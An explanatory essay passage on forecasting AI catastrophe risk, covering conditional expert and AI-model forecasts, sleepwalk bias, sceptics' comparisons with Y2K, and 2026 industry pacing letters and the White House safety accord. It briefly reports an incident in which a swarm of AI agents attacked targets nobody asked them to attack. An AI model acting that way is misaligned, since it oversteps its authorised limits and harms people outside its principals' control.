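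Short-term accuracy has not shown whose long-term forecasts to trust either. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, and later scored the first 38 questions to be settled. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, and that accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. The experts, who were generally more worried about AI, were closer on whether it would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%, and AI did so that July.

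### The latest conditional forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks a large panel for forecasts under different rates of AI progress. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard, launched by the institute in September, on which four leading AI models forecast similar risks. The table shows median forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least about a tenth of humanity.

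| By the end of | Experts, slow progress | Experts, rapid progress | Experts, unconditional | AI models, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 12.3% |

The experts think rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2050 five times as likely, but their 5% is still far below MIRI's 90%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the institute's assumes rapid progress with whatever precautions people take, while MIRI's assumes no aggressive response from governments. Some of the institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, the institute's figures are low partly because people will act on such warnings, so the figures should not reassure anyone who plans to ignore them.

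Smaller disasters are also much more likely, so they may provide evidence sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. The two sides would first have to agree on which kinds of events count as early signs. An AI error that shut down an electrical grid would show that AI can do great damage, but not that AI systems seek power.

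The dashboard also uses a condition that leaves little room for interpretation: the best score that any AI model achieves on an index of capabilities. Each forecasting model predicts that score six months ahead, then estimates the risk if the true score is higher or lower. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own predictions, their estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

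The models now forecast ordinary events about as accurately as superforecasters do. But Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI forecasters were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what caused the harm, as with the mild and severe outbreaks. A world with rapid AI progress might also have more international rivalry, which could be dangerous by itself. Slowing AI down would therefore not necessarily reduce the risk by the difference between the experts' slow and rapid figures.

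According to Alexander, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game about building civilisations, to test whether AI forecasters can isolate a cause. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like. This lets them observe what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can do in the real world.

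## Whether warnings about AI will be acted on

The chance that people will lose control of AI depends partly on how they respond to warnings about it. The philosopher Stefan Schubert argued in 2016 that people who predict disasters too often assume that everyone else will fail to act to prevent them. He named this sleepwalk bias. His examples included Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, forecasts that resources would run out, and warnings about the Y2K bug.

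### Sleepwalk bias and its limits

Schubert suggested two causes. First, extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. Second, people confuse predicting what will happen with warning of what will happen if nobody acts, which makes their predictions too pessimistic.

The bias distorts only one part of a forecast about AI. Take the forecaster who sees a 90% chance of losing control if somebody builds superintelligence without a way to control it, and a 2% chance otherwise. Suppose she ignores how people will respond and puts the chance that somebody builds it at 60%. Her unconditional forecast is

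0.90 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.548

If the response will cut the 60% to 20%, the correct figure is about 20%, and hers is nearly three times too high. Her 90% doesn't change, because it applies only if the response fails.

Schubert offered the bias as one reason to worry somewhat less, though stronger reasons might outweigh it, and he did not claim that people always act in time. He thought that people who study the risk of extinction might already have corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected. He also noted that reassuring predictions can be self-defeating too. He later added that people are more likely to sleepwalk when they cannot see a danger in time or cannot do much about it.

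Readers of his post raised harder objections. One cited the cartoonist Scott Adams, who claimed that humanity always avoids a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. His examples were nuclear war and running out of oil. Another reader asked how many of those disasters had really been on the way. A third objected that the Soviet Union's peaceful collapse had surprised everyone, so it was not a case of people seeing a disaster coming and finding a way out.

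The most serious objection is that the remembered cases are a biased sample. Suppose a century has 100 prominent warnings of disaster. People prevent 30 of the disasters, 30 happen, and the other 40 were never going to happen. Anyone who lists the famous predictions of doom that failed will find 70 cases and conclude that people nearly always cope, when they prevented only half of the 60 real dangers. Readers named some disasters that such lists leave out, including the Second World War and the ruin of major fisheries. One reader suggested collecting a representative sample of past warnings, but admitted that this would be hard. Later generations also tend to underrate past losses because they never knew what was there before.

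### Sceptics who cite past alarms

Other writers use the same history to argue that the earlier alarms were empty and that the alarm about AI is empty too. Some compare it directly with Y2K, as Smith (2026) does in the title of *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes alarm about AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. Its first example is a magazine's claim in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine. That is a poor example of an empty alarm, because India's monsoon failed the next year and American grain probably prevented a very large famine.

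In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) gives a longer list of alarms. After the First World War, a British prime minister predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. The alarm was exaggerated but had some basis. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, though armies almost never used the chemical weapons that had inspired the fear. Schubert's readers cited the same war as a disaster that people foresaw and failed to prevent.

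Mueller's best example is nuclear war. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards one and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. Like Ehrlich's famine forecast, this ruled out prevention, so it was wrong even if people's actions prevented the war. That doesn't settle whether the danger was small. Mueller thinks the international system has proved quite stable, but he also agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint prevented a nuclear war, the danger was real, and the example supports restraining AI.

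The long peace is also little evidence against a 1% annual risk of nuclear war, which would still be a very serious danger. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon 77 years ago. If the risk had been 1% every year since then, the chance of avoiding a nuclear war would have been 46%. At 5% a year, it would have been about 2%, so a risk that high is hard to believe.

Mueller adds that today's alarmists are more cautious than Morgenthau. They give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, so if nothing happens they can announce that they were "90 percent right". He is correct that a calm decade would prove little. Survival would favour a sceptic who saw no danger by only 1.1 to 1, because the sceptic gave it a 100% chance and the alarmists gave it 90%. But this is true of any forecast of an unlikely event, and it doesn't make the forecast evasive, as when a surgeon tells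 a patient that an operation carries a 10% risk of death.

In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticises a forecast with a much shorter deadline. In October 2026 Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe, which they expected within 6 to 12 months. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet or even power and water. Lawson traces such exercises back thirty years, citing a 1996 scenario from the research organisation RAND in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson notes that the United States is now at war with Iran, and that cyberattacks have so far been Iran's least effective response.

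This is better evidence than most failed alarms provide, because the war in the scenario did happen. It still does not show why the attacks did so little. Iran may never have been able to do more, or American defences may have improved after decades of warnings. Smaller cyber disasters have happened. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. The predicted catastrophe has not come, but the danger was real, and defenders probably prevented some of the harm.

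Lawson objects to companies using frightening scenarios to win policies that benefit them, and to journalists treating the worry of important people as evidence, but he does not object to planning. The companies' motive does not make the forecast false, but it is a good reason to ask what the forecast is based on. If no such attack has happened by October 2027, the forecast will have failed, unless the companies can point to an attack that somebody stopped.

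### What people have done so far

Earlier appeals did not stop development. In 2023 many experts signed an open letter calling for a pause on advanced AI, but no leading company paused. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports interviews with some of the first to sign. In 2025 more than 50,000 people signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, but companies kept trying to build it.

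In July 2026 the warnings came from employees of the leading AI companies. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories wanted "the option to buy time", a phrase Reece (2026) quotes from the letter. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

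In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, describes this as a reversal, since Amodei still considers the 2023 letter premature. Amodei changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and because, in one incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

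Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working at the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Governments have so far relied mostly on promises from AI companies. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed that each would form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aims to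 hold a board review. No date is set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

The table separates promises from changes that companies have already made.

| Measure | Stage in early December 2026 | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | A request to the US government | None yet |
| Amodei's five elements | A proposal for a law | None yet |
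| White House accord | Voluntary promises, the first due on 31 December | None required yet |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Under way | Outsiders see more, but the company still decides |
| Wait before a new Anthropic model helps with research | Announced as an experiment | 14 days for each model that advances the field |
| Later training of Anthropic's next model | Decided | A delay of at least six weeks |
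| US restrictions on certain models | Imposed earlier in 2026 | Later or narrower release |

The restrictions in the last row were compulsory. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model. These cases show that a government can hold back a model, but in each case the company had already trained it.

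Anthropic's six-week delay comes closest to a change in what is built. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it pursues the goals its developers intend. The warnings may not be the only cause, since a company also has commercial reasons to protect its weights from theft. The 14-day wait is a smaller step. If Anthropic trained three such models a year, it would keep its newest model out of this research for six weeks in total, while older models continued the work.

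Whether these measures count as acting on the warnings depends on the warning. Nothing in the table would stop somebody from building superintelligence, so anyone who agrees with MIRI would think the response has hardly begun. Amodei believes the danger depends mainly on how carefully companies build AI, so he can count the same measures as progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this belief without arguing for it.

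### How AI differs from the earlier dangers

People responded well to some earlier warnings partly because those problems were easier to solve.

| | Y2K | Ozone | Indian famine, 1960s | Superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fix | Yes | Substitutes for CFCs | Grain, then new seed | None that experts agree on |
| Fixed date | Yes | No | The next harvest | No |
| Who had to act | Countless organisations | Few producers, many governments | A few governments | Few developers now, perhaps more later |
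| Cost | High, but paid once | Fairly low | Moderate | Very high in lost profits and benefits |
| Visible early damage | Minor faults | The Antarctic hole | Two failed harvests | Incidents whose meaning people dispute |
| How long the effort must last | Until the repair | Decades | Years | Until somebody finds a solution |

The most important difference between Y2K and AI may be that the danger from AI has no known fix. Programmers who accepted the Y2K warning knew what to repair, but people who accept the warning about AI may still disagree about whether to ban superintelligence, test it more or build it more carefully.

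The small number of developers looks like an advantage, but each has a strong reason to keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how industry leaders increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, though no company can afford to slow down alone. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 20% chance of building a disastrous system. The chance that at least one of them does so is

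1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

If one of the five developers gives up its whole business, the chance falls by only 8 percentage points, to 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If all five do, the danger from them disappears.

One developer may be enough to cause a disaster with superintelligence, so a warning has to persuade every developer. In the famine example, by contrast, one donor's grain was enough to rescue the country. Partial success also helped with CFCs, because each country that stopped using them reduced the damage by its own share.

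Early damage may help persuade people to act on warnings about AI. Failed harvests persuaded the Indian government to try foreign seed, and the attack by AI agents helped change Amodei's mind. But this only works if smaller accidents come first and people learn the right lesson from them.

The Montreal Protocol shows that restraint can last for decades, but once factories had switched to substitutes, they had little to gain from going back to CFCs. A company that broke a pause on AI could gain a great deal, and the temptation might grow as computing became cheaper. The treaty's success is therefore weak evidence that a pause on AI would hold. Sleepwalk bias is still a reason to expect some response, but these differences make a sufficient response less likely than the famous successes suggest.

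### Forecasts that speed up AI

A warning that AI will become extremely powerful can also encourage people to build it. Investors may conclude that it will be valuable, and governments may decide that they can't let a rival get it first. The forecast would then be partly self-fulfilling. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the development of human-level AI, because he had interested many people in it and helped the AI company DeepMind get funding. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but warnings could plausibly have this effect.

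Anthropic is the clearest current example of a company that both warns about AI and builds it. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", and he argues against a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf concludes that the industry should not police itself, and this conclusion does not depend on doubting Amodei's sincerity.

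Amodei's defence is that a careful company at the front of the field pulls others towards safer practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. He believes Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. This can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe what the AI industry would be like without Anthropic.

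Both effects could be real, and their sizes matter. Suppose the forecaster's total risk of about 20% leaves out the effect of publicity. If warnings attract enough money to raise the chance that somebody builds superintelligence from 20% to 30%, while better safety work lowers the danger if they do from 90% to 70%, the total becomes

0.70 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.224

The risk has risen to about 22%, although the technology is safer. If safety work had lowered the danger to 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 16%.

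Governments can also send both messages at once. Trump backed building more data centres on the day of the White House accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. But warnings are probably no longer the main reason for the race. They could make a large difference when few people believed in powerful AI, but companies now compete for paying customers.

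### What to write down now

If AI causes no catastrophe in the next ten years, people will argue about why, as they still do about Y2K. Forecasters could settle part of that argument in advance by giving numbers and dates. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, said on television in September 2026 that the human species might not be here in five years. "Might" could mean 1% or 60%, so nobody will be able to judge in 2031 how accurate this warning was.

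Forecasters should predict the response separately from the danger. They could give the chance that all six companies meet the accord's deadlines, or that Congress makes outside testing compulsory by the end of 2028. Such forecasts can be checked within a few years. If governments and companies regularly do more than forecasters expected, that will be direct evidence of sleepwalk bias.

People who warn about AI should also estimate how much each measure would lower the risk. A warner who thinks the accord lowers it from 20% to 19% should write that down now, because she could not later credit the accord for a decade without disaster. If she thinks it lowers the risk to 5%, she should name the faults she expects auditors to find and companies to fix.

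Companies hold much of the other evidence. Anthropic could record which weaknesses it found during its six-week delay and test its methods before and after fixing them, much as engineers tested unrepaired computers before 2000 by setting their clocks forward. Auditors could publish how many faults they found and how serious each one was. Both sides should say beforehand how those results would change their estimates.
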